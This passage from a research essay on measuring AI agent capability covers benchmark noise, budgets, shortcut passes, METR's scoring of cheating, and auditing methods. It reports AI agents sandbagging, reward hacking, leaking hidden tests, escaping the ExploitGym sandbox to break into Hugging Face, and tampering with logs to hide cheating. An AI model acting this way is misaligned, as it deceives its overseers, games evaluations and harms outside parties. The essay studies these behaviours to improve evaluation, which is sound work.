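so each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same amount, b, to the score. A test that stops at 5 million tokens would score the agent b points lower than one that stops at 50 million, which could be falsely reassuring in a dangerous-capability test. The pattern gives no reason to think that performance levels off at the largest budget tested.

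A small budget is a fault if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can carry out an attack at all, because it adds construct-irrelevant difficulty. If the claim is only about one model with one scaffold and one budget, the score may be accurate but provide little evidence about what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

The same limit can also affect some models more than others. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached the time limit or its output cap. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

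Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows that memory limits can also hide capability. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic had set up its machines to stop a container the moment it exceeded that amount, and up to 6% of tasks were failing for reasons mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The engineers then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit. With no limit, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by six percentage points.

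Most of the drop in errors came before the success rate rose. Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but produced no detectable change in the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further cut errors by another 1.6 points and increased the success rate by almost four points, because the additional memory let agents use methods that had previously been impossible.

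On one statistical task, some models first install many standard Python packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A generous limit is fairer if the evaluation is meant to measure whether a model can solve the problem by any reasonable method, but a tight one may be appropriate if it is also meant to measure efficient programming. In a smaller test on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

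### Noise and bias

A wrong answer key lowers an agent's score in every repetition of the test, which makes it a source of *bias*. *Noise* is variation that raises the score in some repetitions and lowers it in others. If an evaluator averages m independent runs of a benchmark, the expected squared error of the result is

bias² + σ²/m

where σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run. More runs shrink only the second term.

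Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the noise on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models with two scaffolds at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They repeated each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs. The best and worst of ten identical repetitions differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

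Scores varied between runs even with the temperature set to 0, which should in theory make a model give the same output every time. One model's scores averaged 22.3% but ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The software that runs the models introduces small numerical differences, and the environment can add differences in timing or tool output. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agents then followed different strategies.

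Small improvements are therefore expensive to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises the team's calculation: about nine runs to detect a gain of two points, and about 36 for a gain of one. These numbers match the standard formula for comparing two agents,

m = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where m is the number of runs per agent, δ is the true difference, and the constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ = 1.5 points, the formula gives 8.8 runs for δ = 2 and 35.3 for δ = 1.

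Much of this variation comes from the agent, not the environment. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets the software to an identical state before each run, yet the same model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) repeated 108 professional tasks five times with five agents and excluded runs that failed for infrastructure reasons, such as exhausted credit. Results still varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the agent.

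Random faults in the environment can also bias scores downward, because a crash can turn a pass into a failure but not the reverse. If an agent would pass 60% of its runs and the harness crashes 5.8% of them at random, the expected score is 56.5% however many times the evaluator repeats the test. Discarding the crashed runs corrects this if the crashes are random. But Anthropic found that most of the runs that crashed under its strict limit would have failed anyway, and discarding runs like these makes the score too high. For example, if 47 of 100 runs pass and six crash, discarding the crashed runs gives a score of 50%, but the correct score is 47% if all six would have failed anyway.

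Differences between evaluators' machines can bias a comparison of models. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because model providers respond more slowly when busy, though they did not measure this effect.

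### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model may also decline to do a task, particularly in tests of hacking. Kirgis and colleagues report that AISI researchers found refusals had led them to underestimate models' abilities in a cybersecurity evaluation. Some models refused outright, while others stopped working without explanation. Although a refusal counts as a failure for a company that needs the work done, it is construct-irrelevant difficulty when an evaluator wants to measure what the underlying model can do. Evaluators should therefore count refusals separately from failed attempts. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals, and report that most of the remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceeded the length limit.

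Finally, a score may be low because the model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below its capability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly. Repairing the environment cannot rule out sandbagging. If the score rises after an evaluator fixes a broken tool, the tool was hiding capability, but if it stays low, the model may lack the capability or be withholding it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated monitors that look for deliberate underperformance. These can detect it when the model's reasoning or actions reveal it, but a log without such signs does not prove that the model did its best.

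## Does an unintended solution count as evidence of capability?

An agent that copies the official fix for a calendar bug still produces a working calendar. An auditor who disallows that pass is judging what the test was meant to measure, and someone who only wants a working calendar could reasonably object. The objection matters because accepting it would restore most of some models' passes on SWE-bench Pro.

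### The case for counting every win

Employers pay for results, so a programmer who discovers that somebody has already fixed a bug, checks the fix and installs it has done the job well. Spending two days deriving the same three lines would have been a waste. In its technical report on an incident described below, OpenAI concedes that developers may want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to discourage in training.

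Designers also cannot foresee every legitimate solution. Claude Opus 4.5 failed an airline task because it found a better deal in the policy than the task's writer had noticed. If a test accepts only the expected solution, it partly measures how closely an agent's reasoning matches the designer's, and it may underestimate the strongest agents the most.

Finding a shortcut also takes skill. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. To do this, an agent has to work out how the grader runs and interpret the information it gets back, and programmers need both abilities.

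Finally, people can agree on outcomes more easily than on intentions. Hidden tests give the same result whoever runs them, but the researchers in Luo and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed about whether an agent had passed legitimately.

This case applies only to tasks the agent really solved. An agent that rewrites the tests leaves the bug in place, and no employer would pay for that. Even a legitimate solution may fall short of what an employer wants. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

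### Why a test is different from a job

Fixing the benchmark's calendar bug has no practical use, because the program's developers repaired it long ago and the evaluator will delete the agent's work after grading it. Unlike a repair at work, the fix is valuable only as evidence of how the agent would handle other bugs. A copied fix is poor evidence of that if the other bugs have no published fixes.

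Suppose an agent is tested on 100 bugs, all of which have published fixes within its reach. It repairs 45 by its own work and passes another 15 by copying fixes for bugs it could not have repaired itself, so it scores 60%. At a company where only one bug in ten has a published fix, and where having one is unrelated to the bug's difficulty, the agent should repair about 46.5% of the bugs (45 + 15/10). If half the bugs have published fixes, it should repair 52.5%. The 60% score is an accurate estimate only for a company where every bug has a published fix.

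The argument that an unintended solution counts because it takes skill fails for a similar reason. Working out how a grader runs is a real ability, but a score that mixes it with repair skill in unknown proportions measures neither well. Evaluators interested in the first ability can build a test for it.

Whether the designer foresaw a solution does not affect how well it predicts what the model can do in real use. If a real airline's policy allows the deal that Opus 4.5 found, the model can find it for real customers, so the solution should count. An evaluator has reason to discount a solution if it will be unavailable or forbidden in the setting the claim is about.

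### One shortcut, two claims

Messick addressed this ambiguity in discussing exams whose heavy reading demands hold back poor readers. He added that differences in reading skill are relevant and valid if the tester wants only to predict a performance that itself requires both reading and knowledge. The exam and scores are the same as when the tester wants to measure knowledge alone, and only the claim differs. Messick was discussing construct-irrelevant difficulty, but his reasoning applies equally to construct-irrelevant easiness.

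On Frontier Science, many agents used web search to find the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. The resulting passes are no evidence that an agent can work out a scientific result for itself, or that it can make progress on open problems, where no paper contains the answer. They are evidence that it could help a laboratory answer questions the literature has already settled, because finding the right paper is most of that job. This evidence is somewhat weak, since the benchmark's builders wrote each problem from a particular paper, and a scientist's own question will rarely match one so closely.

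Search can also help an agent with open problems by turning up a method it can adapt. An evaluator who wants to measure that ability should block the source paper and its copies but leave the rest of the web open. Blocking the entire web would remove a tool that working scientists have, so the test would underrepresent the construct.

Caching can similarly distort a speed test. Suppose an agent has to speed up a function that takes 100 milliseconds, and the grader calls the function 100 times with the same input and averages the times. The agent stores the first result and returns the stored copy on every later call, which takes 0.01 milliseconds. The average falls to about 1.01 milliseconds, so the function appears to be 99 times faster, although the calculation itself is no faster.

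If a share r of the calls in real use repeat an earlier input, the average time in milliseconds is

T = 100(1 − r) + 0.01r

If 80% of a web service's requests are repeats, T is about 20 milliseconds, a fivefold improvement. The cache gains nothing in a simulation whose inputs never repeat, because r is 0. The pass is therefore good evidence that the agent can speed up a service with repetitive traffic, although the measured gain is wrong, but it is no evidence that the agent can find a faster algorithm. An evaluator should time the function on a recording of the service's real traffic to measure the gain there, and use a new input for each call to test for a faster algorithm.

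Evaluators can use validity theory to judge whether evidence supports a claim, but not to decide which claim to test. A developer who chooses the claim after seeing the scores can usually find one for which the shortcuts count as evidence, so evaluators should state the claim before the test.

### ExploitGym and the break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a secret flag. In July 2026, while OpenAI was running it on several models with production safeguards off, agents left the test environment and took benchmark solutions from the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Hugging Face reported that challenge solutions were the only customer assets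 the agents accessed.

The stolen solutions are not evidence of the ability ExploitGym tests. OpenAI describes the goal as finding out whether a model can discover and exploit the weakness itself. A model can copy an answer without being able to do this, however hard the answer was to get.

The break-in at Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the correct flag through simpler cheating. Some had read that the benchmark's public grader also checks whether the agent used the intended weakness, and in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the outcome, so it could not have distinguished a shortcut from the intended solution.

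The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and its creators say that some tasks may be impossible. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. If a model passes one of them, the evaluator needs to read the log before crediting the model with a breakthrough. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries on the board. The runs were therefore not independent, and a pass may reflect the work of several agents on different tasks.

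The intrusion is much stronger evidence that the agents can break into real organisations without human direction, which is a different and more serious capability. Nobody had planted the weaknesses, and the target was a working company with its own defences. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its first statement on the incident that abilities seen in simulated attacks carry over to real-world settings. This conclusion is sound even though the event was an accident and not a designed test, because one success is enough to show that something is possible.

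The incident is evidence of what a group of agents can do with a great deal of computing power and few safeguards. The agents pooled their work, and OpenAI found that those using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove the activity. The incident does not show that one agent could manage the attack alone, or how often such an attack would succeed.

Breaking into a company does not show that the agents could have exploited ExploitGym's test programs, which is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The agents tended to look outside the test environment when they were stuck, mostly on tasks that no model had solved. Their failure on the 198 tasks is also weak evidence of inability, since some may have no solution.

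OpenAI therefore needs two separate records. One should state that the affected ExploitGym runs give no clean result for their tasks, and the other should include the intrusion in the assessment of what the models could do to real targets. Simply changing those passes to failures would make the benchmark score cleaner but omit the most alarming finding of the exercise.

### What a shortcut pass leaves unknown

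An agent that copies an answer has not shown that it could have found the answer itself, but it has not shown the opposite either. The result without the shortcut is missing data. If N is the number of tasks, P the number of passes and S the number of shortcut passes, the clean rate C lies within the range

(P − S)/N ≤ C ≤ P/N

If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by a shortcut, C is between 45% and 60%. It is 45% if the agent would have failed all 15 without the shortcut, and 60% if it would have passed them all. Discarding the 15 tasks gives 45/85, or about 53%, which assumes the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest. This estimate is too high if agents mostly use shortcuts when they are stuck, and too low if they mostly use them to save effort on easy tasks.

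The range assumes that the auditor found every shortcut pass and flagged no honest one. OpenAI found that some agents in the ExploitGym runs tried to hide their cheating by tampering with their outputs or message logs, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. The range also assumes that the 40 failures reflect a lack of capability, but an agent that spent its time on a failed shortcut might have passed if it had tried to solve the task honestly.

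Luo and colleagues' counts for 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks put Claude Fable 5's clean rate between 19% and 74%, and Fable 5.1's between 46% and 51%. Fable 5's range contains Fable 5.1's, so these counts can't establish which model is the better programmer.

To narrow the range, the evaluator has to close the shortcut and run the test again. Rerunning only the 15 shortcut passes takes less compute but can bias the result upward. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task without the shortcut and copies the answer whenever it gets stuck. Half its runs are clean passes and half are shortcut passes. If the evaluator keeps the clean passes and reruns the rest, half of the reruns will succeed, and the estimate will be 75% instead of 50%. The estimate is too high because the evaluator keeps the lucky passes and gives the agent a second chance only where it was unlucky. Rerunning all 100 tasks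 avoids this bias.

Whether the rerun is worthwhile depends on the decision the score will inform. A company that requires a score of 40% can accept the agent now, since even the bottom of the range is high enough, but a company that requires 55% cannot decide yet. Counting shortcut passes as failures seems strict on a leaderboard, but it is lenient in a dangerous-capability test, where a lower score makes the agent look safer.

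### How METR scores cheating

METR's time-horizon estimates depend heavily on this choice. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers give an agent six independent runs at each of more than a hundred tasks, and estimate how long a human expert needs for each one. They then fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

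where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

Before fitting the curve, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacks in the runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR defines cheating as any attempt to improve a result by exploiting bugs in the environment or using a strategy the task disallows. Under its standard method, METR marks these attempts as failures.

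The table sets METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, under this rule and the two alternatives, beside the 100-task example.

| Treatment of cheating runs | What it assumes about honest attempts | 100-task example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | All would have failed | 45% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | They would have gone as well as comparable runs | 53% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
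| Count as successes | All would have succeeded | 60% | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so two of the three estimates come from extending the curve well beyond the tasks that support it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold, so the choice of rule probably matters less for other models.

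METR's standard rule gives 11.3 hours, which is a reasonable lower figure but not a best guess at what the model could do without cheating. METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Later evaluations have also used other evidence. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

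### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A *capability* is what an agent can do when it tries under suitable conditions. A *tendency*, or propensity, is how often it does something in a given setting when nobody has asked for it. The rate of shortcut passes mixes the two:

shortcut passes per run = e × a × s

where e is the share of runs that expose a shortcut, a is the share of those in which the agent tries it, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose every run exposes one. A model that tries 80% of the time and succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a rate of 8%, and so does a model that tries 10% of the time and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The first cheats more readily, while the second is better at it. If a new prompt made the second model try every time, its rate would rise to 80%.

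When a model looks for an unintended solution and fails to find one, it shows a tendency that the score does not record. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which o3 searched a task's metadata for a leaked solution, did not find it, and received an ordinary failing result.

Capability is the construct to measure when someone other than the developer might control how the model behaves. A criminal can rewrite the prompt or remove safeguards, so a dangerous-capability test has to measure what the model could do if it tried. Capability is also the construct when a company wants to know which agent can fix the hardest bugs. A few clean successes can show that an agent has a capability, but failures show that it lacks the capability only if it made a proper attempt in a working environment.

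When a company is deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, the construct is the agent's tendency to behave in certain ways. Cheating is then the behaviour to measure, so removing it from the data would invalidate the result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tests this kind of construct by placing models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company and examining how readily they sabotage safety research. A claim about a tendency needs evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in settings similar to the one where the agent will work.

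The ExploitGym incident shows how much a model's behavior depends on the setting. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and system prompt of the production version of ChatGPT. That drop is a change in the model's tendency to attack, and it gives no reason to think the model had become less able to do so. Behavior also varied within the original runs, where some agents read about the intrusion on the message board and declined to take part.

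Training can also strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to cheat. OpenAI found that a model had copied a hidden reference program during training and received a reward for it, which reinforced the behaviour. More recently, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is an improvement, unless the cheating has just become harder to see. METR had warned in June that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

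The same run can also deserve opposite scores depending on whether the evaluator is measuring hacking skill or whether the agent stays within its task. OpenAI is extending its training to reward models that recognise a broken or impossible task and then ask for clarification or stop. On an impossible ExploitGym task, a model that stops gets zero, while one that cheats may get full marks. Neither score measures hacking skill, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent stays within its task should give the model that stops the higher mark.

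## How can evaluators detect and repair the flaws?

Evaluators can find many impossible tasks before any model attempts them by running a program that contains the solutions. Other flaws appear only after agents have taken the test, and evaluators have to find them in the logs.

### Checks before release

Four checks need little or no use of a language model.

| Check | Expected result | Flaws it can reveal | Flaws it can miss |
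|---|---|---|---|
| Run an agent that does nothing | It fails every task | Credit for an untouched environment | Shortcuts that require an action |
| Run a reference solver | It passes every task | Unsolvable tasks, broken tools | A grader that accepts only the reference solution |
| Submit deliberately wrong work | The grader rejects all of it | Tests that check too little | Errors that nobody thought to submit |
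| List what the agent can read, change or contact | The list contains no answers or grader files | Exposed answers, editable graders | Routes the reviewer overlooks |

UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* calls for providing an automatic solver, reporting results for trivial agents, isolating agents from the answers, and clearing leftover data between runs.

Running an agent that does nothing immediately reveals the flaw in τ-bench, because that agent passes 38% of the airline tasks. Evaluators could repair this by pairing each request the agent must refuse with one it should grant, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket and a refund for a refundable one, and giving credit only if the agent handles both correctly. A do-nothing agent would then score zero on these pairs, and so would an agent that grants every request. Deleting the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes would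 be a poor repair, because an airline's agent does have to refuse some requests.

Evaluators can detect changes in the environment by rerunning the reference solver periodically. If it passed a task in January and fails it in June, something in the environment has changed, as the live websites in OSWorld did. To test the reset, evaluators can run the solver, reset the environment, and then run the do-nothing agent. If that agent now passes a task it failed before, the reset did not fully undo the solver's changes.

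The reference solver can pass even when the instructions are wrong. In *ScienceAgentBench*, a set of data-analysis tasks, one instruction specified the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read a different file, recorded at 100 hertz. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) reports that human reviewers had missed this mismatch through several rounds of review.

Wrong submissions test a grader best when they are nearly right. For the calendar job, the evaluator might submit one repair that ignores leap years and another that moves the event to the first of the next month. The evaluator should also submit a correct repair written in an unusual way, to check that the grader accepts it. *Measurement Without Validity* gives a simple example of a faulty grader that a wrong submission would expose. Asked for the capital of France, an agent replies "Paris is not the capital;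 Madrid is", and a grader that searches for the word "Paris" marks the answer correct every time.

These tests take little work to automate. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that runs a benchmark's own scorer on test submissions without calling any model. The program has about 1,000 lines of shared code, plus 111 to 196 lines for each of their three benchmarks.

The evaluator should also call each tool and check that the reported action took place. In MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with clinical records, the agent receives a message that its request to change a record was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The maintainers chose this design and documented it, but the agent does not see the documentation. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), the grader then treats the message as evidence of success. Reading the record back after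 the call would show that it had not changed.

Evaluators should check what the agent can reach from inside the finished environment, using the agent's own permissions. A build script shows only what its author meant to install or remove. SWE-bench's clean-up code, for example, failed to remove some later project versions.

### Automated audits of tasks

Many flaws, like the mismatched data files, are disagreements between two parts of a task that look fine separately. Component-based benchmark auditing (COBA), described in the 2026 ICML paper *AgentSuite*, looks for such disagreements by comparing the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. It applies fixed rules and has a language model review the components. *AgentSuite* reports that COBA's results closely match those of expert reviewers and include problems that are hard to catch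 by hand.

Tu and colleagues call COBA the closest work to their own tool, BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings in a single prompt and asks it to check them against one another. They tested it on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, 17 of which independent experts had already revised to correct 24 problems. The best single model identified 13 of the 24 exactly, and five models together identified 20, at a total cost of under $15.

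The five models also produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, which somebody had to sort. Of the 272 that did not match an expert's correction, 24 pointed to probable faults, which fell into five groups. The sorting took less than an hour. In one case, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not.

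*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI auditor on a much larger scale, checking 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported a major flaw, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those involving agents or tool use. The researchers checked 56 major findings by hand and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. On Terminal-Bench 2, the auditor found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed independently. An auditor this accurate is useful for finding tasks that need human review, but it makes too many mistakes for evaluators to delete tasks without that review.

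### Does a well-designed test still need log analysis?

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut in a long, open-ended task, though they accept that in theory evaluators who build a benchmark properly would not need to read its logs.

Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks twice, once using only the task files and once also using logs of agents' runs. The audit with logs flagged 8.5% more of the tasks as having a major flaw. On average, the audit without logs found only 53% of the major flaws that the audit with logs reported. Some of the additional flaws may be false alarms, but when the researchers checked 25 major findings from the SWE-bench Verified logs by hand, they fully confirmed 92%.

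Good design still matters, partly because evaluators reading logs can find only the shortcuts that some agent has already tried. Removing an exposed answer before release also protects every later run, whereas evaluators who rely on logs have to catch each use of it.

### Four principles of log analysis

Suppose an agent has passed 60 of 100 tasks like the calendar job, and a company wants to know whether the agent can repair bugs that have no published fix. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for using the logs to find out.

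*Choosing the inference to test.* The errors that matter most depend on what the evaluator wants to infer. The company wants to know whether the score reflects the agent's capability. Others might want to know whether that capability will carry over to real work, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. Someone looking for a rare event, such as an agent deleting a database, should mainly avoid missing cases, because a person can easily dismiss a few false alarms. Someone estimating a rate, such as the share of shortcut passes, has to account for both missed cases and false alarms.

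*Evaluators should confirm that the record is complete.* To tell whether an agent broke a rule, a reader needs to see all its instructions, which may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. The log of the calendar job should also contain the output of every command. If it shows that the agent searched the version history but omits the results, a reader cannot tell whether the agent saw the official fix.

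*Evaluators can check a model's labels against human labels.* They start with a broad question, such as whether the agent cheated, and read some logs to turn it into precise conditions. For the calendar job, these might be that the agent viewed the official fix before writing its own and then submitted essentially the same change. A model can apply these conditions to all the logs. People then label a separate sample, which should include logs the model did not flag so that they can find what it missed.

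Human review of failures works only if the raters agree with one another. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which corrects a data-engineering benchmark, measured agreement between raters on 50 sampled results. Agreement on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault was 0.851, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It fell to 0.755 when the raters had to choose among 14 specific causes.

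*Relating labels to outcomes.* The evaluator counts the labelled behaviour separately in passed and failed runs. If nearly all attempts to copy a fix occur in failed runs, copying cannot have raised the score much. Suppose the agent opened the version history in 30 of 100 runs and passed 24 of them, then passed 36 of the other 70. Its pass rate would be 80% with the history and 51% without it, or about 1.6 times as high. This does not prove that the history helped, because the agent may have opened it more often on easy tasks. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims unless the evaluator has run an experiment or something close to one.

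Log analysis supplies what Messick called substantive evidence, which is evidence about the processes test-takers actually use. A log records an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning, so it can show the agent reproducing a bug, tracing its cause and testing a repair. Logs are weaker evidence of what happens inside the model. For example, an agent that remembers the official fix from training can submit it without opening any suspicious file, and its written reasoning may not mention the memory.

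### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a model judge flags 12 of the 60 passes as shortcut passes. Shao and colleagues' hand-labelled logs gave their judge a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76. With the same error rates, the expected number of shortcut passes is

12 × 0.94 / 0.76 ≈ 15

Multiplying the number of flags by the judge's precision removes the false alarms and leaves about 11.3 real cases. Dividing that by the recall adds the cases the judge missed. The agent has about 45 clean passes, three fewer than the uncorrected flag count would give.

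This estimate assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new logs. That is doubtful for precision, because precision falls when honest passes are more common, and they probably are more common among the company's 60.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that does not depend on how common the behaviour is:

π = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the company's logs, π is the true share of shortcut passes and p is the share the judge flags. The judge's recall is q₁, and its specificity, the share of honest passes it does not flag, is q₀. Shao and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged two of 12 honest solutions, so q₀ is 10/12, or about 0.83. With p = 0.20 and q₁ = 0.76, π is about 0.056, or about three shortcut passes instead of 15.

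The two estimates differ so much because they imply different false-alarm rates. An estimate of 15 implies that the judge wrongly flags only about 1.6% of honest passes, while an estimate of three implies about 17%. The hand-labelled sample contains too few honest solutions to settle which rate is right, so the company should label some of its own logs before relying on either estimate.

Small samples also leave recall uncertain. Shao and colleagues estimated it from 38 real cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.87. That uncertainty alone would put the first estimate between 13 and 19. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used a correction that allowed for such uncertainty and could not show which of two experimental conditions was higher, because the interval for their difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

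Correction works even less well when recall is very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction-handling agents that caught only about a fifth of defects. If the judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share could be between 29% and 56%. If it reports none, the formula has nothing to scale up, and only independent human labels can show how common the defects are.

### Does a model judge only move the problem?

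If a benchmark's grader needs validation, so do the judge that reads the logs and whatever validates that judge. Researchers often skip this validation. *Measurement Without Validity*, from August 2026, surveys 55 papers on agent evaluation and finds that 26 report no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The papers were chosen to illustrate different problems, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

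The survey also tested model judges by comparing how its author and three language models each classified all 55 papers. Their chance-corrected agreement was high (0.834) on which agreement statistic, if any, a paper had used, but only 0.536 on whether the statistic suited the paper's design. Between 8% and 10% of the passages the models quoted as evidence did not appear in the papers.

These results suggest asking a judge questions that can be answered from the log, such as "Did the agent open a later version of this file?" A question like "Did the agent solve the task fairly?" also requires the judge to decide what counts as fair. A program can catch invented evidence by checking each quotation against the log.

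Replacing the judge with a fixed rule does not avoid the problem. The rule that looks for "Paris" is consistent but wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study in which such word matching agreed with human raters at 0.049, barely better than chance. A single GPT-4o-mini judge did much better, at 0.567, but was still well below the 0.835 agreement between two people. A panel of three models reached 0.432, no better than the single judge.

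Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent judge. That is plausible, but evaluators still need to test each judge on logs whose correct labels are known, so that they can estimate its errors and decide whether those errors matter for the claim they are making.

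Evaluators can also produce logs with known labels by planting the shortcuts themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) wraps a set of text-based games in software that gives the agent a simulated file system. Depending on the game, the files may include a hidden solution, source code with an exploitable bug, a copy of the opponent's instructions, or a file that changes what the opponent reads. Every action goes through the wrapper, so a fixed rule can record each use of a planted shortcut without a judge.

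The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, played in series of three. Averaged over the four kinds of shortcut, models used one in 17.2% of series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also differed greatly by kind of shortcut. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened a hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of the series that had one. In a separate experiment with five models, shortcut use generally rose as the games became harder.

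Roth and colleagues also report that models won 52.1% of the games in which they used no shortcut, and treat this as a measure of ability without cheating. This figure is probably too high, because if models use shortcuts more often in hard games, the remaining games are easier than average. The rule for hidden solutions also flags any agent that opens the solution file, even if it never uses the answer.

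Roth and colleagues built these games to study how models behave, but evaluators could also use the logs to test a judge. They would give it the logs without the wrapper's records and count how many of the planted shortcuts it finds. Its recall might be lower on real benchmarks, because real shortcuts include ones nobody has thought of.

### Closing a shortcut without breaking the task

Logs can show that an agent copied a fix, but the evaluator has to rerun all the tasks without the later versions to measure how much the copying raised the score. The model, scaffold and budget should stay the same, and the original and changed environments each need several runs.

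The repair can introduce a new flaw. Suppose the evaluator also cuts off the network, and some tasks need a library that the agent would have downloaded. The score then falls partly because of construct-irrelevant difficulty, and the comparison exaggerates the effect of the shortcut. Running the reference solver in the repaired environment can catch this if the solver also has to download the library. Evaluators should also read logs from the new runs, in case agents have found another route to the answers. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating such verification whenever the tasks, agents, harness or graders change.

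Evaluators should repair the part that is at fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-audits 150 public runs and separates grading errors and broken tasks from genuine agent failures, because treating them all alike leads engineers to fix the wrong component. A repaired benchmark needs a new version number because its scores are no longer comparable with the old ones.

Sealing an environment can also make it less realistic. Working programmers have the internet, so a test without it may leave out part of their job. But an evaluator can decide about each resource separately by asking whether the agent would have it in the setting the claim is about. For the calendar job, the evaluator should keep the manuals, the usual software libraries and the project's history up to the bug report, and remove the later history and the grader's files. Local copies of the manuals and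 libraries give the agent what it needs without access to the whole web.

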